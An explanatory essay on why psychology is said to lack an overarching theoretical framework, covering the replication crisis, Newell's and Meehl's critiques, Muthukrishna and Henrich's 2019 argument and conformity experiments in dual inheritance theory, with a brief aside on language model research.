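# The call for an overarching theoretical framework in psychology, and whether language model research could have one

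## What is a theoretical framework, and why is psychology said to lack one?

A theoretical framework is a broad body of connected theories that share premises, such as evolutionary theory in biology. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2019) argued in *A problem in theory* that many branches of psychology have no such framework, and that this is a large part of why so many of the field's published findings fail when someone repeats the study. Psychologists had been unhappy with their theories for decades before that. More recently, researchers have raised the same worry about the study of language models, the systems behind chatbots.

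### What hangs on a single effect

In 1996 the psychologists Bargh, Chen and Burrows published an experiment in which students unscrambled sets of words into sentences. Some students' sets included words related to old age. The experimenters then timed the students as they walked down the hallway, when they believed the experiment was over. Those who had read the old-age words walked more slowly.

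The study had only 30 participants, according to Schupp, Giannouli and Surendran in *Florida Priming Effect*, but the difference it found was very large. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on a psychology researcher's blog, gives it as d = 1.04, where d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread of individuals within each group. A second run of the same procedure gave d = 0.79. With about fifteen people in each group, a d of 1.04 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.8, so the true difference could have been modest even if the study was run correctly. Pashler and colleagues tried to repeat the result in 2011, as did Doyen and colleagues in 2012. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists both attempts as failures. Doyen's team used a larger sample than the original study and suspected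 that the original finding was at least partly an artefact of its method.

Suppose they are right, and old-age words do nothing to anyone's pace. What else would psychologists have to give up?

The slow walking is an *effect*, a regular difference in behaviour that an experiment shows (or, in this case, seemed to show). A *hypothesis* is a specific prediction that data can test, such as that students who unscramble old-age words will take longer to walk down the hallway than students who unscramble neutral ones. A *theory* is a general explanation of a range of findings, and researchers can derive hypotheses from it. Bargh and colleagues did have a theory, which was that thinking about a kind of behaviour, or seeing someone else do it, makes a person readier to behave that way, and that this can happen without any intention.

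Getting from there to a prediction about the hallway takes several steps. The words have to call up the stereotype of old people, the stereotype has to bring to mind its other traits, including slowness, and the idea of slowness has to affect how people walk. For the second step, Bargh and colleagues relied on a 1989 experiment by Patricia Devine, who showed white Americans words tied to the stereotype of African Americans, too briefly for them to notice. None of the words concerned hostility, yet these participants judged a stranger's ambiguous behaviour as more hostile than a control group did. Testing the theory this way also requires *auxiliary assumptions*, extra assumptions that lead from a theory to a testable prediction, and researchers can blame any of them when the prediction fails. Perhaps the words were too weak, or the new students had a different picture of old age.

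So the failure does limited damage even to the theory behind the study. The same 1996 article includes an experiment in which students who had unscrambled words about rudeness waited 326 seconds on average before interrupting an experimenter's conversation, compared with 519 seconds for students given neutral words. Of the 34 students, 21 never interrupted within the ten minutes allowed. Doubts about the walking result give some reason to doubt this one too, since the same theory predicted both. But whether students slow down, speed up or walk at the same pace doesn't change what psychologists believe about other topics, such as memory or attachment.

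A framework connects a theory to the rest of its field. Within the framework of evolution by natural selection, biologists have several competing theories of why animals help one another. One of them, kin selection, is summarized by Hamilton's rule, according to which genes for helping spread when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of helper and recipient, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is usually a half, and for half-siblings a quarter. If the help is worth 3 units to the recipient, the hypothesis is that an animal will help a full sibling at a cost of up to 1.5 units, but a half-sibling at a cost of only up to 0.75. A species that treated the two alike would be a puzzle. Biologists would ask whether the animals can tell their siblings apart, whether a rival theory of altruism fits better, or whether the simple rule applies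 at all, since it may hold only where selection is weak. Some of these questions concern auxiliary assumptions. But *r* comes from genetics, and *b* and *c* from reproduction, and biologists rely on both to explain much else, so they cannot simply dismiss the result as a curiosity.

### The replication crisis

The walking study is one of many published findings in psychology that did not recur when someone repeated the study. The discovery of this problem, mostly during the 2010s, is called the *replication crisis*. In a landmark 2015 project, 270 researchers working as the Open Science Collaboration tested the findings of 100 articles from three leading psychology journals. *Can a Good Theory Be Built Using Bad Ingredients?* reports that about a third replicated.

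The newest large estimate is somewhat more favorable. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They used samples large enough that the median study had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. In psychology, the rate was 49.0%, or 28.4 of 58 papers. The count is fractional because the team tested several claims from some papers and counted each claim as a fraction of a paper. The effects were also smaller in the replications. In psychology, the median correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.11, so the share of variation that two measures have in common (the correlation squared) fell from about 8%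 to about 1%.

Some shrinkage was bound to happen because the team selected only positive results, which include more than their share of results helped by chance. The success rate also depends on how success is measured, and it ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen measures. The rise from a third to a half isn't evidence that psychology improved between the two projects, because they drew on different sets of papers.

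Most explanations of the crisis concern method: small samples, noisy measures, and journals that prefer to publish positive results. Some psychologists think there is also a deeper *theory crisis*, meaning that psychology's theories are too weak or too disconnected to guide research, however good its statistics are. Tyner and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in their own planning. A 2009 study of American political behaviour, for instance, used President Obama as its example. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of whatever country the participants live in. The right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim, and there is no way to tell without a theory. They write that calling a new study a replication is "a theoretical commitment".

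People can judge a fair amount without an explicit theory, though. In the research programme this study belongs to, two groups of human forecasters predicted which findings would replicate, with peak accuracies of 76% and 78%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). It is unclear what the forecasters based their predictions on, but anybody can recognise a tiny sample or a barely significant result as a warning sign without a general theory of human behaviour.

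### The complaint before the crisis

In 1973 Allen Newell, who worked on both psychology and artificial intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University, commented on the papers at a symposium. He admired the individual papers but was distressed by what they amounted to together. *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973) listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, and 24 either-or questions that they used to make sense of them, such as nature versus nurture or serial versus parallel processing. A new phenomenon would prompt many experiments, each meant to settle one of these questions, as in the game of 20 questions. Newell objected that the questions were never settled, and instead became less clear until people tired of them.

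One of Newell's examples concerned listening with two ears. When a person hears three pairs of items, with one item of each pair in each ear at the same moment, it is easier to report all the items from one ear and then the other than to report them pair by pair. Hundreds of papers had tried to clarify whether the time needed to switch between channels caused this. A 1972 paper then explained it by memory decay, calculating how long each item has to wait before the listener reports it. Newell declined to judge the calculation but was confident that it would not end the argument.

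He attributed the problem partly to the subject matter. The same person can do the same task by very different methods, depending on goals and small details of the set-up, so researchers can always explain a result by suggesting that participants used another method. He also thought that psychologists carried only a very loose verbal summary from one experiment to the next. He proposed remedies that would force researchers to connect their results: building models complete enough to carry out an experimental task from start to finish, explaining every part of one complex activity such as chess, or writing a single program that performed many of the small laboratory tasks.

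In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) compared theories in the developed sciences with those in what he called the soft areas of psychology, such as clinical and social psychology. He wrote that a theory in the developed sciences either becomes accepted knowledge or is abandoned when facts contradict it. In soft psychology, people are enthusiastic about a theory at first, then the results turn inconsistent, the excuses multiply, and people eventually lose interest. When Meehl was a student around 1940, the journals were full of "level of aspiration", the idea that what people demand of themselves explains many other things about them. By the 1970s it had nearly vanished from the textbooks, though nobody had refuted it. Much the same happened to the "risky shift", the claim that groups take more risks than individuals do. A reviewer of 196 papers on it from the 1960s found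 the original problem still unsolved.

Meehl put part of the blame on significance testing. Two groups of people almost always differ a little on almost anything, so a study with a large enough sample will nearly always find a significant difference. Such a result is therefore a very weak test of a theory that predicts only "some difference". He wanted theories to predict numerical values, or failing that, ranges and the shapes of curves. He also listed twenty features of human psychology that make it hard to study. One is that decisive events in a person's life may go unrecorded, and it is hard to see how a better framework would solve that problem.

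The personality psychologist Walter Mischel complained in a 2008 column, "The toothbrush problem", that psychologists treat theories like toothbrushes, and nobody wants to use anyone else's.

These are the impressions of prominent researchers in the field, who chose their own examples. Newell admitted that he put his list of phenomena together in a few minutes.

### Counting theories

*A decade of theory as reflected in Psychological Science (2009–2019)*, a 2021 paper by McPhetres, Albayrak-Aydemir and colleagues, made a more systematic check. It examined all 2,225 articles with original data that *Psychological Science*, a leading journal, published in those years. The journal covers the whole field and asks contributors for theoretical significance, so theory should be easier to find there than in most places. A text search found the word "theory" or "theories" in 1,605 of the articles.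 Two trained coders then independently scored how each article used the word, and another reader resolved disagreements.

Of the 1,605 articles, 33.58% named a specific theory and 15.33%, or about 246, explicitly claimed to test a prediction from one. Those 246 articles make up 11% of the full set of 2,225. The team also counted 359 different theories by name, most of which appeared in a single article. Signal detection theory had the most mentions, with 27, followed by prospect theory with 21 and attachment theory with 17. Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer tells a signal from noise, and researchers often use it as a tool for analysing data.

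The typical named theory appeared once in eleven years, and the great majority of articles were not presented as tests of any theory. These findings support Mischel's joke rather well.

The count is weaker evidence that psychology lacks a *framework*. Coders found it hard to decide whether an article was testing a theory. They agreed 74% of the time, but the kappa statistic, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. McPhetres and colleagues attribute this to vague writing in the articles. They may be right, but the 15.33% figure is uncertain either way. The search also left out the word "model", which some psychologists use where others say "theory". The team did check "hypothesis" and found that 9% of the articles used it for something that amounts to a theory, too few to change the overall result.

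A bigger problem is that there is no matching count for a science with a framework. Biologists who describe a new beetle rarely say they are testing natural selection, because it is so well established. McPhetres and colleagues argue that theory should not stay implicit, because readers then could not tell which body of knowledge an article adds to. That seems fair where hundreds of theories compete for attention, but less so for premises that everyone in a field already shares. Counting names also doesn't reveal the connections between theories, which are what make up a framework. Life history theory, one of the more popular entries with 15 mentions, does come from evolutionary biology, but one would have to read the other 358 theories to find out whether they share premises.

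### Language models

In 1973 Newell was pessimistic about psychology, but he felt that artificial intelligence had what it needed to build on its own results. The programs he had in mind followed rules that people had written, whereas today's language models learn from text. A *language model* is a neural network that gives probabilities for the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. In *pre-training*, the first and longest phase, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant, using examples and *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs more likely when they receive a high score. Nobody writes the resulting habits into the model by hand, so researchers have to discover them by experiment. Critics now make Newell's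 complaint about this work too, because researchers are finding effects faster than anyone can explain which ones to expect.

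## What did Muthukrishna and Henrich argue?

Michael Muthukrishna trained as an engineer and teaches economic psychology at the London School of Economics. Joseph Henrich, of Harvard, studies how culture and genes together shaped human psychology. They agree that psychologists need better methods and statistics, but they expect these reforms to make individual findings more reliable without showing how the findings fit together. They quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that a collection of facts is no more a science than a heap of stones is a house.

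Muthukrishna and Henrich don't number the steps of their argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Many published findings in psychology do not replicate, and nobody knows how many of the others hold outside rich Western societies. (Empirical)
2. Many branches of psychology have no general framework from which researchers can derive predictions. (Empirical)
3. Researchers without a framework take their hypotheses from intuition, personal experience and the common sense of their own culture. (Empirical)
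4. Any real behaviour has far too many possible explanations for researchers to test them one at a time. (Partly empirical)
5. Without a framework, researchers cannot tell which results are surprising, where a result should hold, or what it implies about other topics. (Conceptual: it depends on what a framework is, not on data)
6. Better methods do not fill these gaps. (Conceptual)

Conclusion: the lack of frameworks is a large part of the replication crisis, and psychologists should adopt or develop some.

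The recommendation to develop frameworks follows fairly well from these premises. The claim about what caused the crisis also requires that hypotheses derived from a framework turn out to be true more often than hunches do. Muthukrishna and Henrich don't measure this, but an example shows why it might matter. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hunches, of which 10% are true, in studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. They will get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so 36% of their positive results will be wrong. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, the same studies will give 400 correct positives and 25 false ones, so only 6% will be wrong. This helps only if the framework is roughly right, since a mistaken one could produce worse hypotheses than common sense.

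### The broken vase

The philosopher Charles Peirce used the word *abduction* for reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. Deduction goes from premises to what must follow from them, and induction from observed cases to a general rule. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that science mostly proceeds by abduction, and they illustrate it with a broken vase that has several possible causes: an open window, a cat that has left her basket, and a suspiciously quiet toddler watching television in the next room.

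One could test each suspect separately, by putting another vase next to the window, watching what the cat usually does, and questioning the toddler. But it helps to know how strong a wind has to be to topple a vase, which way the window faces, how high cats can jump, and when the toddler's programme was on. If the vase stood on a shelf that no cat can reach, the cat can't have knocked it over, and there is no need to watch her. This knowledge comes from outside the case and is useful for other vases too. It can also suggest explanations that nobody would have thought of from the scene alone.

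Testing every suspect is reasonable when there are only three, but human behaviour is harder. Suppose that ten conditions might alter some effect, such as the participants' age, income and country, and that each has two versions. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, so with 100 people in each, a full test of this one effect would take more than 100,000 participants. Some experimental designs need far fewer people, but they assume that most of the conditions don't interact, which is already a small piece of theory. The list of ten also includes only the conditions somebody thought of.

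Muthukrishna and Henrich therefore call experiments "arguably the last resort". They would first look for existing evidence that distinguishes between the rival theories, and run one large, decisive experiment only if there is none. This rule seems too strong for a young science, because abduction needs something to explain, and somebody has to observe it first.

### When a result looks wrong

In 2011 physicists in the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos, particles with almost no mass, that seemed to travel faster than light. Other physicists strongly suspected a mistake, because the result contradicted special relativity, which had explained so much else. They were right, and the team later found a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Biologists would similarly suspect a mistake if someone reported a fossil rabbit from the Precambrian, which ended more than 500 million years ago. They would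 first check the date of the rock, because the find would conflict with nearly everything they know about the order in which animals evolved.

The contrasting case is the "paradox of choice", the claim that people are less likely to buy something, or less happy with it, when they have more options. In the best-known experiment, shoppers at a tasting table bought more jam when it held 6 varieties than when it held 24. A 2010 meta-analysis pooled many such experiments and found an average effect of about zero, but left open that an unidentified *moderator*, a condition that makes an effect stronger or weaker, could explain the positive results. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that if Americans preferred fewer choices and Germans didn't, psychologists would have no principled way to decide whether this was a failed replication, a cultural difference, or exactly what a theory of cultural differences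 would predict.

They also think the question is badly posed. People who face 30 possible mortgages don't usually give up on buying a house. How people handle many options should depend on how important the decision is and on what they know, for instance about other people's choices.

The contrast is somewhat unfair to the choice research. In the simplest economic models, people can ignore any option they don't want, so extra options should never put them off buying. The jam result conflicts with that, which is partly why people found it interesting. Muthukrishna and Henrich themselves count this economic model of behaviour as a framework, so it isn't quite true that no result could violate anything, although they have a point within psychology. The neutrinos and the rabbit are also extreme cases. Plenty of ordinary results in biology, such as the exact number of eggs a particular beetle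 lays, would surprise nobody if they came out a little differently.

### Five requirements for a framework

Muthukrishna and Henrich give no checklist for judging a framework, but the text contains five requirements. With a good framework, researchers should be able to do the following:

1. Derive predictions in many domains from shared premises. Someone who knew the premises, but not the data, should be able to reach the prediction.
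2. Rule hypotheses out. There should be results that the framework's users would have to count as evidence against it, as biologists would with the rabbit.
3. Separate expected findings from surprising ones, so that they know which results to check again. A finding can be surprising without being impossible, so this is a matter of degree.
4. Work out in advance where a finding should hold: in which populations, and under what conditions. Adding a moderator after a replication has failed doesn't count.
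5. Link findings across domains, so that a result on one topic changes what researchers expect on another. The study of old-age words and slow walking failed here.

A framework can do well on some of these and badly on others. Very broad premises make it easier to connect many topics, but premises vague enough to fit any result rule nothing out. None of the five refers to evolution. Muthukrishna and Henrich want a general theory of *human* behaviour to be plausible in evolutionary terms because humans evolved. They also prefer frameworks with formal models but don't require them.

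### Why religions favour children

Evolutionary biologists distinguish between *ultimate* explanations of why a trait came to exist and *proximate* explanations of the mechanism that produces it now. The proximate explanation for why sex feels good is that it releases dopamine and other chemicals in the brain. This doesn't explain why sex has that effect and hitting one's head doesn't. The ultimate explanation is that animals that enjoyed sex left more offspring.

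Muthukrishna and Henrich use the distinction to explain why religions tend to encourage having children. The proximate explanation is that religions teach that family and community are valuable, and believers find meaning in raising children. The ultimate explanation is that religions that encourage births grow at the expense of those that don't, so they make up most of the surviving religions. For example, two religions might each start with 1,000 members. If each couple in the first raises four children who stay in the faith, and each couple in the second raises two, then after five generations the first has 32,000 members and the second still has 1,000.

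Their real cases are the Mormons, who promoted large families and have about 16 million members; the Quakers, whose attitudes to having children are much like those of nonreligious Americans and who have fewer than 100,000 members in the US; and the Shakers, an offshoot of the Quakers that demanded celibacy. The paper wrongly places all 16 million Mormons in the United States, where fewer than half of them live. It also describes the Shakers as "no longer with us", though there were three of them in August 2025, up from two a few months earlier, according to WBUR's *With new member in Maine, the number of Shakers in the U.S* (2025). That growth doesn't hurt the argument much, since a celibate group can survive only by attracting converts. But conversion complicates the Mormon case too, because Mormons send out many missionaries and a comparison of three groups can't separate the effect of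 births from the effect of conversion.

An ultimate explanation is supposed to lead to predictions about mechanisms. For example, if a change in the environment favours male birds that mate with several females, biologists can predict how the birds' testosterone levels will change, because they know how the hormone works in related species. Some researchers doubt that evolutionary theory is as useful for studying memory or vision. Muthukrishna and Henrich concede that predictions about mechanisms are only as precise as our knowledge of a species' ancestry and development. That is a big concession, because this knowledge is limited for most of human psychology.

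### The potato puzzle

Muthukrishna and Henrich want theories in mathematical form because people are bad at working out what their own assumptions imply. They show this with a puzzle. Someone has 100 kg of potatoes that are 99% water by weight, and leaves them to dry until they are 98% water. How much do the potatoes weigh now?

The potatoes weigh 50 kg once they have dried to 98% water. At 99% water, 100 kg of potatoes contain 1 kg of solid matter, which remains because drying removes only water. That 1 kg is now 2% of the total, so the total is 1 kg ÷ 0.02 = 50 kg. If they dried to 97% water, they would weigh 1 kg ÷ 0.03, or about 33 kg.

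If intuition fails at a problem that takes one division, it is unlikely to do well with a population whose members learn from one another over many generations. A formal model also makes a theory easier to criticise, since anyone can change one assumption and calculate how the predictions change. And it makes it harder for researchers to adjust their predictions to fit the results. Many psychologists now *preregister* their studies, meaning they record their prediction and planned analysis before collecting data. A prediction derived from a published model is already on record, and is better justified than a hunch.

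The models Muthukrishna and Henrich have in mind mostly predict the direction of a change rather than its exact size, which is less than Meehl wanted. The potato example also favours their argument because everybody agrees that drying removes only water, whereas a model of human behaviour can be free of mathematical errors and still start from false assumptions.

### Testing Western intuitions on Western people

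Henrich and two colleagues introduced the acronym WEIRD in 2010 for people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. About 88% of humanity lives elsewhere, but most psychologists and their participants are WEIRD. A psychologist turns an intuition about how people behave into a hypothesis and tests it on students who grew up with habits much like the psychologist's own. When the test succeeds, the psychologist concludes that the hypothesis is true of humans in general.

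In the ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Western participants often split the money equally, and some researchers explained this as part of humanity's evolved psychology. Later studies found that ideas of a fair offer vary widely between societies. Similarly, researchers believed that people process faces mainly in the right half of the brain. According to Muthukrishna and Henrich, a strong bias to the right exists only in populations that can read, because learning to read takes over part of the corresponding region on the left. They imagine a psychologist from Venus who arrives when everyone on Earth can read, finds the brain area that recognises words, and concludes that humans have a reading instinct.

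Muthukrishna has since described a similar case in an interview with Nesterak, *Moving Behavioral Science from Alchemy to Chemistry*. The Coffer illusion is a picture that people can see as rectangles or circles. In Britain and the United States, about 80% of people saw only rectangles, and about 19% saw rectangles first and circles later. In Namibian villages, 48% saw only circles, and 48% saw circles first. Muthukrishna said the researchers didn't know why, though the result fits an old hypothesis that people who grow up among straight edges and right angles become better at seeing them.

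These cases are good evidence that psychologists have mistaken local habits for human nature. They are weaker evidence that psychologists need a framework, because researchers exposed the mistakes by testing people in other places, which doesn't require a general theory. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2019) answer that even a careful catalogue of cultural differences wouldn't explain where those differences come from. The Coffer result illustrates this well. A framework, however, wouldn't prevent such mistakes if WEIRD scholars built their own intuitions into its premises, though those intuitions would be easier to spot in a formal model.

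### The objections they foresaw

Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that the replication crisis has hit the least theoretical fields hardest: social psychology within psychology, and applied fields such as medicine. They add that behavioural economics, which has formal theories, replicates slightly better than psychology. This is their reply to the objection that, since other fields have replication problems too, psychology's lack of theory isn't to blame.

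This reply is weak. The sources they cite on medicine are about laboratory research, including cancer biology, and biologists have the kind of framework that psychology is supposed to lack. Newer figures on economics also weaken the reply. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, compares replication rates across fields in the large 2026 project *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. Economics had the lowest rate of these fields, at 42.5%, against 49% in psychology, 52% in political science and 63.1% in education. Hardly anyone would call education research more theoretical than economics, yet its replication rate was higher. The samples are small, though, so the order could easily change.

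Research methods may also help explain social psychology's poor replication record. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, used a machine learning model to estimate, from the text of thousands of papers, how likely each was to replicate. The estimates were significantly lower for experiments than for other kinds of study. If social psychologists rely more on experiments than, say, personality psychologists do, that could explain part of the gap between the two fields' replication records without any difference in theory.

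Another objection is that psychologists have made many reliable discoveries without a framework. Muthukrishna and Henrich agree, noting that people had gunpowder before the periodic table and bred animals before Darwin. The later theories helped scientists sort this older knowledge. Chemists could explain why gunpowder works and why no chemical reaction would turn lead into gold. Muthukrishna and Henrich also concede that applied research can succeed without a framework, since a trial can show that a drug works whether the idea came from a theory or from traditional medicine. Both replies are reasonable, but they weaken the claim that the lack of a framework caused the crisis. If work without a framework can produce reliable findings, the lack of one cannot by itself explain the unreliable ones.

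Some psychologists would rather look to neuroscience, which directly examines how the brain works today. Muthukrishna and Henrich answer that culture shapes brains as well. For example, reading activates somewhat different regions in English and Chinese speakers. They also cite a study in which holding someone's hand, even a stranger's, weakened the brain's response to a threat, and a later one in which holding a stranger's hand had this effect only in wealthy, well-educated white women. They are right that a brain scan alone cannot show whether a response is universal. But the hand-holding studies are awkward evidence for them, because the difference between the results may be cultural or may be a fluke, and they have just argued that nobody can tell which without a theory.

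Their reply about Bayesian statistics is better. Bayesian methods combine new data with a *prior*, the probability that a researcher gave to the hypothesis beforehand. With the error rates used earlier, a positive result makes a hypothesis 64% likely to be true if the prior was 10%, and 94% likely if it was 50%. Researchers who can choose the prior freely can therefore push the result in the direction they like. Bayesian statistics doesn't justify the choice of prior, but a good theory would. One could also base the prior on the share of similar studies that have replicated, or ask forecasters, who have a fairly good record.

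They are also mostly right about big data. With a larger dataset, researchers can be more certain that two things are correlated, but unless they know why, they can't tell whether the correlation will hold in another population or twenty years later. Even a dataset that covered every population in the world couldn't include the future. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that data may be enough for practical problems where only prediction matters.

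### From one example to a theory of everyone

In 2019 they called the field "wide open" and said that psychologists should explore many options. They offered their own framework, *dual inheritance theory*, as one example. It holds that two interacting lines of inheritance, genes and culture, shape human behaviour, and its models predict, for example, when people copy a majority. They also acknowledged that some parts of psychology, such as the study of perception and Bayesian models of how people think, already have productive frameworks.

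Muthukrishna has become much more confident since. His 2023 book *A Theory of Everyone* combines dual inheritance theory with four "laws of life", which concern energy, innovation, cooperation and evolution. He applies these laws to bacteria as well as businesses. *The Cultural Evolution Revolution* (Darwinian Business, 2024) quotes a passage from the book that describes the human sciences as "going through puberty", in a revolution on the scale of Newton's or Darwin's. He told the physicist Carroll that "we know the rules" (*Michael Muthukrishna on Developing a Theory of Everyone*), and told Greenberg that there is now "a formal mathematical predictive theory of human behavior and societal change" (*Is there a grand unified theory of everyone?*, 2024). On a podcast with Italia (*A Theory of Everyone*, 2024), he compared the theory to a periodic table that can separate sense from nonsense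 in public policy.

This claim needs much more evidence than the earlier argument. A reader can agree that psychology should have a framework without believing that this one is correct, let alone ready to guide policy on immigration or inequality.

In the interview with Nesterak, Muthukrishna was more modest about what the theory can predict. Nesterak raised an old objection to laws of human behaviour, which is that people, unlike planets, may change their behaviour when they learn about theories that describe it. Muthukrishna answered that biology is a better model for behavioural science than physics. Biologists know the rules by which living things evolve, though they can't predict the results as precisely as physicists can. He also said that most behavioural science is still at the stage of alchemy. Presumably he thinks the theory exists but most researchers have yet to use it.

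His main example there is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Psychologists discovered it "completely empirically", he says, so when it fails to appear somewhere, they can only answer that people differ and context matters. He thinks theory does better. For poor people in harsh conditions, a loss can be catastrophic, so it would be shocking if they were not loss averse. Researchers could test this prediction about where the effect should hold. But he adds that affluent people "may or may not" show loss aversion, which is consistent with any result for that group.

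## Does dual inheritance theory deliver what they asked for?

Conformity is the example that Muthukrishna and Henrich worked out most fully for dual inheritance theory. It is a favourable test of the theory because they chose it and both helped run one of the main experiments.

### When copying pays

An animal can inherit a useful behaviour through its genes, work it out by trial and error, or copy it from others. The speed at which the environment changes largely determines which of these natural selection favours.

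Suppose people need to know which local plants are safe to eat. Trial and error always finds the answer, but the time and stomach aches reduce the benefit to 80%. Copying a parent who had the right answer avoids those losses, but it only works if the plants are still the same. If they change once in 50 generations, copying works 98% of the time and does better than trial and error, but if they change every other generation, it works only half the time and does worse. If they stay the same for hundreds of thousands of years, natural selection can make the preference genetic, so nobody has to learn it. Copying therefore does best at intermediate rates of change. According to Muthukrishna and Henrich, evidence that came a decade after the early models showed that our ancestors evolved in these conditions. That is encouraging, though "intermediate" covers a wide range of rates.

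But if everybody copies, nobody notices when the plants change. *Model 19*, part of a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, describes a solution in which "critical learners" copy first and use trial and error only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. In simulations, they outcompete both those who only copy and those who never copy.

Once a species relies on copying, its culture can change which genes are useful. Humans, for instance, genetically inherit guts that are too short for a diet of raw food. These guts would be a serious handicap if people didn't also learn from each other how to make a fire and cook.

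Learners also have to choose whom to copy. Formal models suggest that selection can favour copying successful people, people whom others copy, and majorities.

### Copying a majority more than its share

Following a majority makes sense if people are right more often than wrong and form their opinions independently. *Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019) traces this result to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority of three people is right about 65% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 75%.

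The conformity prediction uses the same arithmetic. Suppose 60% of a village sows in spring and the rest in autumn. A newcomer who copies one villager at random (*unbiased* copying) has a 60% chance of sowing in spring. Another newcomer looks at three random villagers and does what most of them do. The chance that all three sow in spring is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two do is 43.2%, so this newcomer has a 64.8% chance of sowing in spring. If each new generation follows this second rule, the share of spring sowers rises from 60% to 65%, then 72%, then 80%. Under unbiased copying, it would stay at 60% on average.

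*Conformist transmission* means copying the majority more often than its share of the group would predict, as the second newcomer does. According to *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, even a slight bias of this kind eventually makes the more common behaviour nearly universal. Conformist transmission could therefore help explain why members of a group resemble one another while neighbouring groups stay different.

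Muthukrishna and Henrich describe the bias with an S-shaped curve:

Pr(copy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(b − c)))

Here *b* is the share of people who show the behaviour, and *c* is the share at which a learner is 50% likely to copy it, which is one half when there are two options. The strength of conformity, *a*, sets how steeply the curve rises around *c*, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. With *a* = 10 and *c* = 0.5, a learner copies a behaviour 73% of the time when 60% of people show it, 88% of the time when 70% do, and 12% of the time when 30% do.

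The published prediction is that *a* is greater than 5, which is a weak requirement. At exactly 5, a learner copies a 60% majority 62% of the time, and copies majorities above about 85% slightly less often than their share.

This claim differs from the one that made conformity famous. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to match a line with one of three others after six to eight actors had answered aloud. People made almost no mistakes when alone. When the actors all gave the same wrong answer, 123 participants answered wrongly 36.8% of the time, according to *The power of social influence*, which also reports an average of 25% across 44 close replications. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticizes textbooks for dwelling on those who gave in, though about two thirds of the answers were independent.

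Asch showed that people conform in the everyday sense, but this was not conformist transmission, because participants followed a unanimous group far less than 100% of the time. The result doesn't refute the theory either, because the simplest models describe a learner whose only information is what others do, and Asch's participants could also see the lines. Muthukrishna and Henrich complain that the hundreds of experiments that followed kept adding conditions under which people conform more or less, with few connections to research on persuasion or on how children imitate.

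### What happened with two options

Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011) ran an ambitious early test in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*. They tested nine hypotheses from evolutionary models in four experiments with 99, 57, 38 and 61 people, nearly all students at the University of St Andrews. The tasks included judging which of two sites had more apples, whether two shapes were the same shape seen from different angles, and which of two tones was higher. Participants earned more for correct answers.

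All nine hypotheses received support. People relied more on others when they were unsure, when the task was hard, when finding out for themselves was expensive, and when the others agreed with each other. They also preferred to copy those who had done well. These results are solid, but a sensible person would have guessed most of them without evolutionary theory.

The S-shaped curve is less obvious, and the results for it were mixed. In the relevant experiment, 57 participants each judged 24 pairs of shapes. They answered alone, rated their confidence, saw the choices of up to twelve others, and answered again. Morgan and colleagues found the curve only when participants had low confidence and saw many other people's choices. Even then, a bare majority wasn't enough to make people copy disproportionately, whereas the threshold in the models is 50%.

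Morgan and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate the influence of other people's choices from that of the participant's own first answer. The social influence alone was S-shaped and symmetrical, as the theory predicts. They concluded that people use social information in a conformist way, though the resulting behaviour "may not be conformist". Muthukrishna and Henrich reproduce the graph of this isolated influence as a typical S-shaped curve. The graph is legitimate evidence about one influence on a decision, but a reader could easily mistake it for a graph of how often people chose each answer.

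### More options, stronger evidence

The most original prediction concerns choices among more than two options. *Adaptive Social Learning Strategies in Temporally and Spatially Varying Environments* (Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich, 2012) extended the conformity models to any number of options, *N*. If people chose at random, each option would attract a share of 1/*N*, so a larger share suggests that people have some reason for choosing it. The model therefore predicts that *c* = 1/*N*.

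Suppose six out of ten colleagues use the same statistics program. If there are only two programs and everyone chose by tossing a coin, at least six would end up with that program 38% of the time. With four programs and random choice, it would happen only 2% of the time. So the same 60% is much stronger evidence that the colleagues know something. (It could still be a shared mistake, or a discount.)

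Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, tested this at the University of British Columbia. They recruited 101 people and used data from the 74 who passed two attention checks. In each of ten rounds, participants saw between two and six lines for three seconds and picked the longest. They then saw the real choices of the others in their group, none of whom were actors, and chose again for money.

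With two options, participants changed a little over 10% of their answers, and with six options almost 30%. The fitted curve also became steeper as the number of options grew, and its midpoint fell:

| Number of options | Predicted midpoint (*c*) | Observed midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 17% | 35% |

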